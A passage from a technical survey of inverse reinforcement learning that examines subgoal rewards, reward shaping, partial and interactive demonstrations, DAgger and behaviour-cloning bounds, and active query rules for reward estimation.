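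In a pilot study in virtual reality, this cut demonstration time by 61% and demonstration size by 72%. The robot finds the gap by reasoning before it tries anything, so, unlike with HI-IRL, nobody has to watch it fail or name subgoals in advance. The person still has to understand the request correctly. Diehl and colleagues describe a version of the task in which a chair blocks the drawer. Someone could move the chair as the robot asked but leave it between the robot and the plate, and the robot still could not finish the job. A person demonstrating the whole task would probably have noticed the problem, because they would have had to pick up the plate.

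## Whether subgoals and partial demonstrations give a better reward

Pan and colleagues claim that HI-IRL does more than save demonstrated steps. They argue that demonstrating failed subtasks also produces a better reward function, because it concentrates the data around the subgoals. Their argument has four steps:

1. Subgoals appear in nearly every expert trajectory, and other states appear in fewer.
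2. Maximum entropy IRL gives higher rewards to states that appear more often in the demonstrations.
3. A good reward function gives subgoals higher rewards than the states around them.
4. Extra demonstrations around the subgoals therefore improve the learned reward.

Step 1 is true by the definition of a subgoal. For step 2, Pan and colleagues note that a fully trained learner meets each feature as often as the expert did, so a state that is frequent in the demonstrations is also frequent in the learner's behaviour. They conclude that its reward must be higher. For step 3, they compare two trajectories that differ only in their last state, which is a subgoal in one and an ordinary state in the other. They consider it intuitive that the trajectory ending at the subgoal is more probable. Under maximum entropy IRL, a more probable trajectory has a higher total reward, so the subgoal must have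 a higher reward than the ordinary state.

Both inferences fail to separate a state's reward from the value of the states it leads to. Commuters who cross a toll bridge every morning pass the toll booth on every trip, but we wouldn't conclude that they enjoy paying the toll.

### What the gradient does at a doorway

Maximum entropy IRL changes a state's reward according to the difference between the learner's expected visits and the expert's average visits. If every route crosses a doorway exactly once, both numbers are 1, so the doorway's reward stays at its starting value. More demonstrations would not change this, because the expert's average would still be one visit. Adding 10 to the doorway's reward would add 10 to the total for every route, so the routes' relative probabilities would stay the same.

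A state that appears often in the demonstrations can even end up with a lower reward than one that appears less often. Suppose the agent must pass through a left or right cell beyond the doorway to reach the goal, and the expert goes left in nine demonstrations out of ten. All rewards start at zero, so the learner's initial policy goes each way half the time.

| | Expert's average visits | Learner's expected visits at the start | Reward after training |
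|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Left cell | 0.9 | 0.5 | +1.10 |
| Right cell | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.10 |

Training raises the left cell's reward and lowers the right cell's until the learner also goes left nine times in ten, which happens when the two rewards differ by ln 9, or about 2.20. The doorway appears in more demonstrations than the left cell but has a lower reward, which contradicts step 2. A state's reward rises only if the expert visits it more often than the learner expects to.

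If the agent can also stay put, the doorway's reward may even fall. When the learner sometimes waits in the doorway, its expected number of visits there is more than one, while an expert on the shortest path visits exactly once, so the update lowers the reward. Pan and colleagues use a neural network, and training it on one cell can change its output for cells that look similar. The doorway's reward may therefore change along with its neighbours', but its own visits still contribute nothing when the learner's expected count matches the expert's.

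The frequency argument does work for places that experts always visit by choice. If every delivery driver detours to a depot they could bypass, a learner looking for the shortest route will predict routes that skip the depot, so the gradient will raise the depot's reward. The depot meets Pan and colleagues' looser definition of a subgoal but not their stricter one, because some possible routes skip it.

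HI-IRL can also raise a doorway's reward through its failure term, which adds a bonus if the learner's current policy sometimes reaches the doorway but its failed attempts did not. The doorway would get this bonus even without extra demonstrations.

The conclusion in step 4 may still be right for a different reason. A demonstration of a leg the learner failed shows the expert's choices in states where the learner chooses badly, and the expert's and learner's visit counts do differ there. When a car keeps missing its turning point, the useful data may come from the stretch of road before it, where the car can still go the wrong way.

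### When a demonstration stops early

Partial demonstrations can make the reward worse if the algorithm treats them as complete trajectories. In an invented example that is not from the HI-IRL paper, a corridor has three states, A, B and C, with the goal at C. The expert demonstrates the whole path from A to C once. The learner then fails to get from A to B three times, so the expert demonstrates that step three times. By the next update, the learner walks all the way to C.

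| | Expert's average visits | Learner's expected visits | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | none |
| B | 1 | 1 | none |
| C | 0.25 | 1 | falls |

The update lowers the reward of the true goal because three of the four demonstrations stopped before reaching it. If the learner can only walk on to C, the reward of C keeps falling as long as training continues. If it can also stop at B without penalty, the reward of C settles at −1.10, where the learner goes on to C a quarter of the time. More partial demonstrations of the first leg lower the reward further, so with nine instead of three, it would settle at −2.20.

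Demonstrations that start late don't cause this problem, because HI-IRL calculates the learner's expected visits from the same mix of starting states as the demonstrations. If the expert had shown B to C three times, the expert's average visits to A, B and C would be 0.25, 1 and 1. The learner would start at A only a quarter of the time, so its expected visits would be the same. By this reasoning, an expert can safely demonstrate the final turn into a parking space on its own, but not the drive up to it.

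Pan and colleagues do not say how they handle the shorter horizon of a partial demonstration. Their formula for the expert averages visits over all demonstrations, and their formula for the learner adds up visits over time without giving an end point. They may have stopped counting the learner's visits at the length of each segment, which would solve the problem in this corridor. Their learner reached its goals in the tests, so either they used a correction like this or the effect was too small to matter there.

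A more general remedy is to use a likelihood over individual actions, as Bayesian IRL does. The full demonstration then contributes one factor for going forward at A and another for going forward at B, while each partial demonstration contributes only a factor for A. The likelihood of all four is

P(forward at A)⁴ × P(forward at B).

No factor describes what happens after a segment ends, so stopping early doesn't count against C, and the partial demonstrations now count in its favour. Suppose the agent can go forward or wait, only C has a reward, the discount factor is 0.9 and β, the expert's reliability, is 1. If C is worth 10, going forward from A is worth 9 and waiting for a step first is worth 8.1, so the expert goes forward with probability 0.71. If C is worth 1, the two values are 0.9 and 0.81, and the probability is 0.52. The three partial demonstrations are therefore about 2.5 times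 as likely if C is worth 10 as if it is worth 1.

Maximum entropy IRL also has a version that works action by action. When moves have no random outcomes, its gradient for a segment compares two quantities:

(what the learner expects to meet from the start of the segment) − (what the expert met during the segment + what the learner expects to meet after it)

In the corridor, the expert's segment covers A and B, and the learner's own plan from B adds C. This total equals the learner's expected total from A, so the gradient is zero.

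Where a segment ends does not affect this likelihood, as long as the stop itself is not recorded in the data. If a person stops the car at B because the segment is over, and the software records a decision to stay at B, the learner will treat it as evidence that C isn't worth reaching.

### Bonuses that make a learner loiter

A designer who skips the frequency argument and gives the subgoals a higher reward by hand can keep the agent from ever reaching the goal, because the agent collects a state's reward on every step it spends there. Suppose an agent is standing in a doorway, ten steps from a goal worth 100, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no other rewards. Going to the goal is worth about 39. If the doorway gives a reward of 4 per step, staying there forever is worth 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 40, so the best policy is never to leave. If the agent can't stand still, a larger bonus will make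 it step out and back in forever.

Randløv and Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of four states leading to a goal. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Each round trip then gives a total of 1, so without discounting, enough round trips give more reward than reaching the goal.

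The paper behind those slides, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), established which bonuses are harmless. They are the ones produced by potential shaping, which also makes rewards ambiguous in IRL. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Φ has the opposite sign from the earlier formula. In the row of four states, Klassen sets Φ to 0, 3, 6 and 9, and to 9 at the goal. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now earns −4, so a round trip earns −2, the same as without the bonus.

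Along any path from s, the potential the agent gains on entering a state cancels the potential it loses on leaving it. This leaves only −Φ(s) and a term for the end of the path, which disappears under discounting or if the final state has a potential of zero. An action that was worth Q(s, a) is now worth Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in s loses the same amount, so the best action does not change.

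Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other change can make the agent's best policy worse in some tasks. Other bonuses may still be safe in a particular task. For example, a doorway that every route crosses exactly once can have any bonus, since no route can avoid the bonus or collect it twice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the changes that preserve the best policies.

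In HI-IRL, optimal demonstrations therefore can't reveal a subgoal bonus that doesn't change which behavior is optimal, so whether to include one depends on how fast an agent will learn from the reward.

### How subgoal rewards speed up learning

An agent that gets a reward only at a distant goal receives no useful feedback until it stumbles on the goal. Subgoal bonuses can help it much earlier. Ng and colleagues tested this in a grid where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. They chose a potential that roughly estimates the remaining cost:

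Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of how many steps it takes to reach the goal. If t is 40, Φ starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag, reaching −4 when the agent has all four. According to the paper, potentials of this kind can substantially reduce learning time.

The ideal potential is the true value of each state, meaning the most reward an agent can still collect from there. With that potential, the agent could find the best action by comparing immediate rewards, without planning ahead. Nobody knows these values before solving the task, but a count of completed subgoals is often a reasonable substitute.

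*STO-RL* (Gu, Yuxin Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea with subgoals from a language model. Like HI-IRL, it assumes that every successful trajectory passes through the subgoals, but it also assumes that they come in a fixed order. The potential Φ is −(t/T)(1/k), where t is the current step, T is the maximum length of an episode and k is the stage the agent has reached. Halfway through an episode, Φ is −0.5 in stage 1 and −0.25 in stage 2, so moving up a stage earns a bonus. On four navigation tasks, agents trained with STO-RL learned faster and succeeded more often than those trained with competing methods, even when the language model got some subgoals wrong. STO-RL starts with a known reward for reaching the goal, so its subgoals only have to speed up learning.

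### Finding subgoals in the demonstrations

In HI-IRL, a person marks the subgoals. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, instead look for points where the expert switches from one kind of movement to another, such as when a car stops pulling forward and begins to reverse. Their hierarchical IRL slides a short window along each demonstration, groups the windows by the kind of motion they contain, and marks a transition wherever the group changes. A region where transitions from several demonstrations fall close together becomes a subgoal. From five demonstrations of parallel parking, the method found two intermediate subgoals, one for positioning the car and one for orienting it before reversing.

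Krishnan and colleagues warn that putting rewards at the ends of segments doesn't work, because nothing then enforces the order of the segments. In their example, an agent has to visit one cell and then another on the far side of a narrow passage. Inside the passage, the right direction depends on whether the agent has already visited the first cell, which can't be determined from its position alone. They therefore give the state a marker for each subgoal, which switches on when the agent reaches that subgoal after all the earlier ones. With k subgoals, there are only k + 1 possible stages. Maximum entropy IRL then learns weights for the ordinary features and the markers together. HI-IRL has no such memory, since the state in its experiments is only the agent's position, plus its orientation in the parking task.

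In the parking test, Krishnan and colleagues trained a reinforcement learner on each reward and recorded the best success rate it reached. They ran the test once with the car's speed visible to the learner and once with it hidden.

| Reward | Speed visible | Speed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Default task reward | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Distance to the next subgoal, with no IRL | 0.99 | 0.93 |
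| Hierarchical IRL | 0.97 | 0.96 |

When the learner could see the car's speed, every reward eventually led to a good policy, and the rewards differed mainly in how soon they did so. After 1,250 episodes, hierarchical IRL succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the baseline. When the speed was hidden, knowing which subgoals the car had already reached also made a large difference to the final result. But by the end of training, a simple reward for getting closer to the next subgoal did almost as well as the learned one. IRL mostly made learning faster, with the learner collecting about three times as much reward over the course of training.

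Krishnan and colleagues also built two tasks to show where their method does badly. The first was a maze with a single route, where adding subgoals slowed learning by 60%. Ordinary IRL already reveals the route there, so the subgoal markers only make the problem larger. By Pan and colleagues' definition, every cell on that route would be a subgoal, so the definition doesn't help in choosing where to divide the task. The second was a pinball game, where each bounce changed the ball's motion and the method wrongly identified the bounces as subgoals.

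*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) uses subgoals instead of a single reward for the whole task. It assumes that in each state the expert is heading for some subgoal, which has a positive reward while every other state has none. The method infers which states share a subgoal and where that subgoal is, and it favours grouping states that are only a few steps apart. The user doesn't have to specify the subgoals or their number in advance. Because the method uses a likelihood over individual actions, it can also place a subgoal beyond the end of a demonstration. Šošić and colleagues point out that a recording may have ended before the expert reached the subgoal.

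This design also avoids loitering, because a subgoal attracts the agent only from the states in its own group. If the expert walks through a doorway and keeps going, this suggests that the doorway itself belongs with the next subgoal.

Loitering did cause a subtler problem. When Šošić and colleagues applied the usual softmax to a short upward walk in a grid, it favoured subgoals along the top edge and in the corners, even where the walk gave no evidence for them. An agent can return to these cells often and collect their reward each time, which inflates the value of heading there. The researchers instead compared the relative advantages of actions, so scaling the reward or adding a constant to it makes no difference.

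On randomly generated tasks with 100 states and 10 actions, the method learned policies that lost less reward than those of maximum entropy IRL. The comparison covered 100 runs and used a simulated expert that chose the best action 90% of the time. The advantage held even when many states had rewards, the case where subgoals describe the task least efficiently.

The same kind of task served for a test of interactive teaching. The learner started with one state-action pair and then repeatedly asked the expert for an action in the state where its own prediction was least certain. Šošić and colleagues tried three measures of uncertainty:

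- the entropy of the predicted actions
- the probability that the most likely action was wrong
- the gap between the two most likely actions

Averaged over 200 runs, all three reduced the loss faster than asking about random states. The paper shows this as curves and gives no percentage for the improvement. The tasks had random dynamics and didn't necessarily contain a bottleneck like a doorway, so the gain probably came from asking about states where the learner was uncertain.

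One drawback is that the method predicts actions without computing an explicit reward. A person can recover the likely subgoals afterwards, but these form a plan of separate targets, without weights showing how the expert makes trade-offs.

### Subgoals from language models

*Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) uses a language model to divide a task into subgoals. For a game in which an agent needs a key to open a door, the model proposes several sequences of subgoals, such as picking up the key, opening the door and reaching the goal. The method trains an agent on each sequence and keeps the sequence that gives the highest average return. A second model infers the active subgoal from the current image, and the learned reward depends on that subgoal. The language model replaces the person who marks subgoals in HI-IRL, but choosing between its sequences requires an existing measure of success. *Subtask-Aware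 Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) learns a reward for each stage from demonstrations that come already divided into subtasks.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest of these systems to IRL. A language model reads expert and random trajectories and writes a reward function as Python code. It can first pick out the expert states that solve the task, then treat all other states as negative examples, including the rest of the expert's own. This is nearly the opposite of the frequency argument, since a doorway that appears in every demonstration would count as a negative example unless reaching it solved the task.

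The language model then revises the code, focusing on states that the current version scores wrongly. An agent trains on the best version, and its trajectories join the negative examples for the next round, much as HI-IRL learns from failed attempts. If the agent learns poorly, the language model rewrites the reward so that it rises steadily along the expert's trajectories. This brings back rewards for intermediate progress, but only to help the agent learn. Because these rewards are not differences in potential, the agent might loiter to collect them, although the next round could correct this by using the loitering agent's states as negative examples.

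On four simulated movement tasks, agents trained on rewards written by an open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, achieved 83% to 98% of the return of agents trained on the true reward. Each reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model. GRACE works from a fixed set of expert demonstrations. It collects new failures from the agent but cannot ask the expert for another demonstration.

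## Fixed demonstrations compared with interactive ones

HI-IRL differs from GRACE, which learns from fixed demonstrations, in two ways. The expert demonstrates while the learner is still learning, and a rule picks which part of the task to demonstrate. Comparing only these two methods would therefore not show how much asking for new demonstrations helps. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs a middle case in which the learner asks for help at random points in its own attempts.

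| Demonstrations compared | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Offline, from the expert's usual starting points, against queries at random points | Interaction helps |
| Queries at random points against queries chosen by a rule | Selection helps |
| Offline against queries chosen by a rule | At least one of the two helps |

Pan and colleagues compared HI-IRL with offline maximum entropy IRL but included no intermediate condition, so their comparison can't separate the effect of how states are selected from other effects. Šošić and colleagues isolated that effect by comparing uncertain states with randomly chosen ones.

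The random points have to come from the learner's own attempts. If an experimenter draws them from a list of every state in the task, the expert can label them all before learning starts. The comparison then involves no interaction and tests how well the data cover the task.

Researchers have analysed the value of interaction most closely in imitation learning, where the learner copies the expert's actions without estimating a reward. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each demonstrated state.

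### How small errors compound

Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits. A wrong action may take the learner to a state that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it gets everything wrong from there on. An error at the first step then costs up to T, a first error at the second step costs up to T − 1, and so on. Each of these events has a probability of at most ε, so the expected extra cost is at most

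ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the task length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound more loosely as T²ε and point out that in some tasks the cost really does grow this fast.

The lost reward grows more slowly with task length if the learner knows what to do in the states its own mistakes lead to. Here ε is the error rate in the states the learner itself visits, and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert starts out doing the whole task and the learner takes over one step at a time, beginning with the first, each handover loses at most u, and only when the learner's action differs from the expert's. All T handovers therefore lose at most uTε in total, which is linear in the task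 length.

With an error rate of one in a thousand and u = 3, the two bounds are as follows.

| Task length | No recovery, εT(T + 1)/2 | Recovery, uTε |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.05 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| 400 | 80.2 | 1.2 |

The linear bound is useful only when mistakes are easy to correct. On a cliff road, where one mistake can be fatal, u may be close to T, which makes the bound quadratic again. The table also uses the same ε in both columns, although a learner trained only on the expert's states has no guarantee of a low error rate in other states.

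### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to achieve a low error rate in the states the learner itself reaches. The algorithm dates from 2010 and was published in conference proceedings in 2011. Like behaviour cloning, it begins by training a policy on the expert's demonstrations. The learner then takes control, and the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The learner adds these labels to the earlier data, retrains on all of it and repeats the process. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of about uTε, where ε is the lowest error rate that any single policy could have achieved on the states from all the rounds.

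In one test, a person steered a kart around a floating track in a racing game, and the learner had to steer from the image on the screen. With behaviour cloning, more laps of demonstration did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. DAgger used the same amount of data, about 1,000 labelled images per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off. A second test used Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy never learned what to do when Mario was pressed against one, and he often got stuck there. DAgger's learner got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those states.

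DAgger has no rule for choosing queries, because the expert labels every state the learner reaches. Its advantage over behaviour cloning is therefore evidence that interaction helps, but not evidence about whether choosing queries helps.

### When offline copying is enough

In 2024, a new analysis cast doubt on the idea that interaction is needed to stop errors from compounding. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which makes the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible instead of counting wrong predictions. Suppose the expert never acts at random and the learner chooses from a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's. With probability 1 − δ, the regret relative to the expert is then at most

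8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where R is the largest total reward a run can give and n is the number of complete demonstrations. With 1,000 candidate policies and δ = 0.05, 850 demonstrations keep the regret below a tenth of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T, and the regret grows linearly with the task length, as it does for DAgger.

The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. If the learner and the expert start in the same state and face the same random outcomes, they visit the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, and the learner can estimate it from the expert's demonstrations alone. A disagreement reduces the total reward by at most R. The quadratic bound multiplies an error rate per step by the number of steps, which does not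 account for the extra information a longer demonstration gives about the expert's policy.

Foster and colleagues also proved that interaction can't improve on this result in general. They constructed a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, offline or interactive, has regret of at least a constant times T/n. This holds even if mistakes are easy to repair and the learner knows the dynamics.

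The result measures data in complete trajectories and assumes that one policy, with one set of parameters, governs every step. Interaction can still help a learner that trains a separate policy for each step, because DAgger's guarantee then depends on u, which may be much smaller than R. It may also help when no candidate policy matches the expert exactly, since the remaining error can again grow with the task length. This could explain the kart result, because the learner computed its steering as a weighted sum of the colours in a 25 × 19 image, and a person's steering is unlikely to fit that formula. In the Mario test, the expert could see the game's internal state, but the learner couldn't.

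Foster and colleagues met the assumption in their own experiments by giving the learner the same kind of neural network as the expert. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, regret did not grow noticeably with the length of the task. It did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complicated policy.

One example from Foster and colleagues separates the effect of interaction from the effect of selecting which states to ask about. They added to the two-policy task a state where the expert's action would immediately reveal which policy it follows. The expert never visits this state, so offline demonstrations can't include it, and DAgger doesn't reach it either because its learner copies the expert. Both methods still have a regret of at least a constant times T/n. A learner that deliberately visits the state and asks the expert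 what to do needs only a handful of episodes, however long the task is. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it proves that selection can help greatly where interaction alone doesn't help.

### When the expert charges by the state

With interaction, an expert can label a single state from a thousand-step run, which is far less work than labelling the entire run. Counting whole trajectories misses this difference, so Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, obtains the correct action for that state from the expert, and updates the policy before running it again.

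They make the same assumptions about the expert as the offline result does. Suppose each answer costs C times as much as one step of an offline demonstration, with C at least 1. The price of N answers would then buy CN/T complete demonstrations. Leaving out constants, the guarantees for the same money are

- offline: R·T·log|Π| / (CN)
- interactive: u·T·log|Π| / N

so the interactive guarantee is better when C is well below R/u. In a thousand-step task with a reward of up to 1 per step, where a wrong action costs at most 20 to repair, R/u is 50. A driver who demonstrates ten steps a second and takes five seconds to label a snapshot has a C of exactly 50, so interaction would offer no clear advantage. With labels that take half a second, C is 5 and interaction has the better guarantee by a factor of ten. These are upper limits on regret, however, and the actual regret of either method may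 be much lower.

Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots, with a trained neural network as the expert. When an answer from the expert counted the same as a demonstrated step, STAGGER matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks with half as many labelled states. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks. STAGGER picks its states at random, so these results are further evidence that interaction helps even without targeted queries.

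They also describe a task in which neither source of data is enough alone. The expert drives along the edge of a cliff and occasionally drifts onto a safe slope, from which it returns to the edge. A wrong action on the edge is fatal, while a wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, where the learner stays trapped unless it has learned how to leave. The expert never enters the rest area, so offline demonstrations don't show how to leave it. A purely interactive learner keeps falling off the cliff before it can ask about most of the edge. A learner that starts with enough demonstrations to cover the edge soon reaches the rest area and can learn the way out by asking a few questions. Li and Zhang proved that this combination can match the expert with a small fraction of the expert effort that either source would require alone. HI-IRL also starts with demonstrations and then adds interaction.

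### Recent experiments with equal budgets

Experiments on much larger systems in 2025 and 2026 have compared interventions with an equal amount of offline data. In *DreamVLA*, Park, Rasyad and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to act on camera images and written instructions. The expert was another program with access to the simulator's internal state. They trained two versions of the robot's policy, each on 800 successful trajectories. One version learned only from complete demonstrations. The other learned from 200 complete demonstrations and 600 corrections, in which the expert took over at a random moment in a failed attempt.

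| Task | Success with 800 demonstrations | Success with 200 demonstrations and 600 corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0% | 54% |
| Open a drawer | 54% | 60% |
| Press a button | 57% | 69% |
| Walk to an object and pick it up | 0% | 18% |

Each success rate comes from 100 trials, so the difference for the drawer could easily be chance, but the difference for picking up an object could not. Adding more offline data had stopped helping, since 800 demonstrations gave almost the same success rates as 200. Corrections start partway through the task, so they are probably shorter on average than full demonstrations, and the comparison may understate their advantage per step. On the other hand, it doesn't count the expert's failed corrections, which Park and colleagues discarded. The experiment also can't separate the effect of interaction from that of selection, because the expert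 took over only in failed attempts.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to fix bugs in software. A stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took over partway through the learner's attempts, at moments chosen at random without checking whether the attempt was failing. After training on 961 takeovers and 961 full demonstrations, the learner solved 39.0% of the 500 problems in a standard test, 4.6 percentage points more than after training on 2,000 full demonstrations. Even with 3,000 full demonstrations, it solved only 36.0%. As in Li and Zhang's cliff example, a mixture worked better than either kind of data alone. Lauffer and colleagues trained the model only on the expert's part of each run. When they also included the learner's own part, the result fell to 31.8%, barely above the 31.2%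 from before the extra training.

That experiment measured its budget in trajectories, which may not reflect the cost of the expert's help. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) measures the total cost of running the expert model, including work the researchers later threw away, and has all three arms needed to separate the effect of interaction from that of selection.

The researchers compared full demonstrations with takeovers at random moments. In a question-answering task that required searching Wikipedia, two-step takeovers gave accuracy 0.5 points higher than the best offline set and cost 20% less. In command-line tasks, three-step takeovers gave 5.4 points more and cost 83% less, though the uncertainty in the gain ranges from 0.4 to 10.4 points. In a simulated household, even full-length takeovers had no clear advantage.

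To test selection, the researchers compared takeovers in all attempts with takeovers only in failed ones. The second rule is close to HI-IRL's. Restricting help to failures, and keeping only the takeovers that succeeded, cut the expert's cost by 30% in question answering and 42% in the household tasks. Accuracy fell by 0.5 and 1.4 points respectively, but only the 0.5-point difference was statistically clear. Dropping the last steps of the longest takeovers recovered most or all of the loss. Selection therefore saved money here but did not improve the learner. The researchers did not spend the savings on more failed attempts, which might have improved accuracy at an equal cost.

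In all these experiments, the expert was a program that could take over instantly. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, instead worked with human operators and a real robot with two dexterous hands. They began with 200 demonstrations of each task. On four tasks with a marker pen, adding operators' corrections worked better than adding the same number of new demonstrations, whether the total was 250 or 300 episodes.

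Taking over was awkward, however, because the robot's hand jerks at the switch if the operator's fingers are in a different position, and the recording then begins with the operator's hand realigning instead of with the correction. Zhu and colleagues had the robot move back to where it was up to five seconds earlier, showed the operator how to match its pose, and blended the commands over two seconds. They did not use corrections for a fifth task, turning the pen within one hand, because the robot could return its joints to an earlier position but not the pen.

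Human corrections can also make a policy worse. In *BEE* (2026), another real-robot study, a baseline that collected and imitated an operator's corrections ended up performing worse than its starting policy.

### What changes when the learner has a reward

All of these learners copy actions, and much of the benefit they get from interaction is learning how to recover from mistakes. A learner that has a reward and a model of the dynamics can often work out how to recover by planning again, as it would after a change in the environment. Foster and colleagues cite earlier work in which knowing the dynamics, or being able to practise without the expert, makes regret grow more slowly with the length of the task.

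Replanning has limits. If the model of the dynamics is wrong, the agent may misjudge where its recovery actions will lead. The learned reward may also be unreliable in places the expert never visited, particularly when a neural network computes it from images and those places look unlike the demonstrations. When the agent fails, the cause may be its reward, model or planner, and another demonstration helps mainly with the reward.

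Planning also doesn't resolve ambiguity about what the expert wants. In Foster and colleagues' two-policy task, knowing the dynamics doesn't help, because the learner has to find out which of the two policies the expert follows. The ambiguity is more severe in reward learning, since many rewards fit the same behaviour. These theorems don't address it directly, because they bound the regret of the learned policy but not the distance between the learned reward and the true one.

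A learner that can plan should therefore benefit from interaction mainly through answers that rule out reward functions, and the states it happens to visit may be poor places to ask. In the six-cell grid, an agent that has seen only the walk from X, and estimates grey at −2, takes the white route from X every time. If the expert labelled every state along the way, as in DAgger, each label would repeat what the demonstration had shown. A single question at Y would tighten the limit on grey from −1 to −3.

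## Asking for the right action in states the learner chooses

To choose which state to ask about, a learner has to estimate how useful the answer will be before receiving it. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) gave the first query rule for IRL in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner keeps a posterior over rewards, as in Bayesian IRL, and asks the expert for the right action in the state where the expert's policy is most uncertain under that posterior.

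Uncertainty about the reward itself would be a poor guide for choosing which states to ask about. In a corridor with only one way to go, the expert's action is the same under every reward function, so the learner gains no information by asking, even if it knows nothing about the corridor's reward.

### The entropy rule

The learner starts with a few state-action pairs from the expert and repeats four steps:

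1. Draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior and work out the policy that goes with each.
2. For each action in each state, sort the sampled policies by the probability they give that action, using K equal intervals between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the entropy of the resulting shares and average it over the actions.
4. Ask the expert for the action in the state with the highest average, and add the answer to the data.

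The score of a state x is therefore

H̄(x) = −(1/|A|) Σₐ Σₖ μₓₐ(k) log μₓₐ(k),

where |A| is the number of actions and μₓₐ(k) is the share of sampled policies whose probability for action a falls in interval k. The score is zero if the policies all fall in the same interval for every action, and it rises as they spread out. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

Suppose that in the six-cell grid a white cell is worth −1, a grey cell is equally likely to be worth −2, −3.5 or −5, and β is 1. The table uses ten intervals and only the two direct routes from each start.

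| | Grey is −2 | Grey is −3.5 | Grey is −5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of going left at X | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 bits |
| Chance of going down at Y | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 1.58 bits |

The learner asks for the right action at Y because the three rewards give probabilities in three different intervals there, while at X two of the probabilities fall between 0.9 and 1.

This score is zero in a state where every sampled reward makes two actions equally good, because each reward gives both actions a probability of 0.5. The expert's action there is still random, so the entropy of the predicted action, one of three measures Šošić and colleagues used, would be high. A learner guided by entropy could keep asking about that state without learning anything.

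### Where the rule saved questions and where it did not

Lopes and colleagues first tried the rule on a line of 21 positions from −1 to 1, with a reward that peaks at 0.15. The expert began by giving the correct action at three positions at each end. That left 15 positions, and 16 places where the best action could switch from right to left. The learner asked about 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and then had the correct policy everywhere. Asking about the positions one by one from the left would have taken ten questions. The rule's choices were close to bisection, which finds a point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

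Two larger tests, each averaged over 50 trials, compared the rule with asking about random states. In a 15×15 grid where only the position of the goal was unknown, the learner using the rule reached the same error with about a third as many answers. In a 10×10 grid where every cell had its own unknown reward, the rule had no apparent advantage.

Lopes and colleagues attribute the difference to how far an answer generalises. If only the goal's position is unknown, an expert who goes north rules out every goal due south. If each cell has an independent reward, any policy is possible, and the learner can infer little about the action in one cell from the action in another. Lopes and colleagues expect any query rule to offer only a mild advantage in that case. The gains Šošić and colleagues found on random 100-state tasks are consistent with this explanation, because their model assumes that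 nearby states tend to share a subgoal.

A computational shortcut may also have contributed to the failure. Sampling the whole posterior for a 100-state task required about 12,000 rewards, and the learner had to solve the task again for each one. In both grid tests, Lopes and colleagues instead searched for the best-fitting reward and sampled only around it, which required about 70 solutions in a similar task. They warn that this can misrepresent the posterior if quite different rewards fit the data equally well. In the 10×10 grid, the learner had to judge its uncertainty about 100 separate rewards from 40 such samples.

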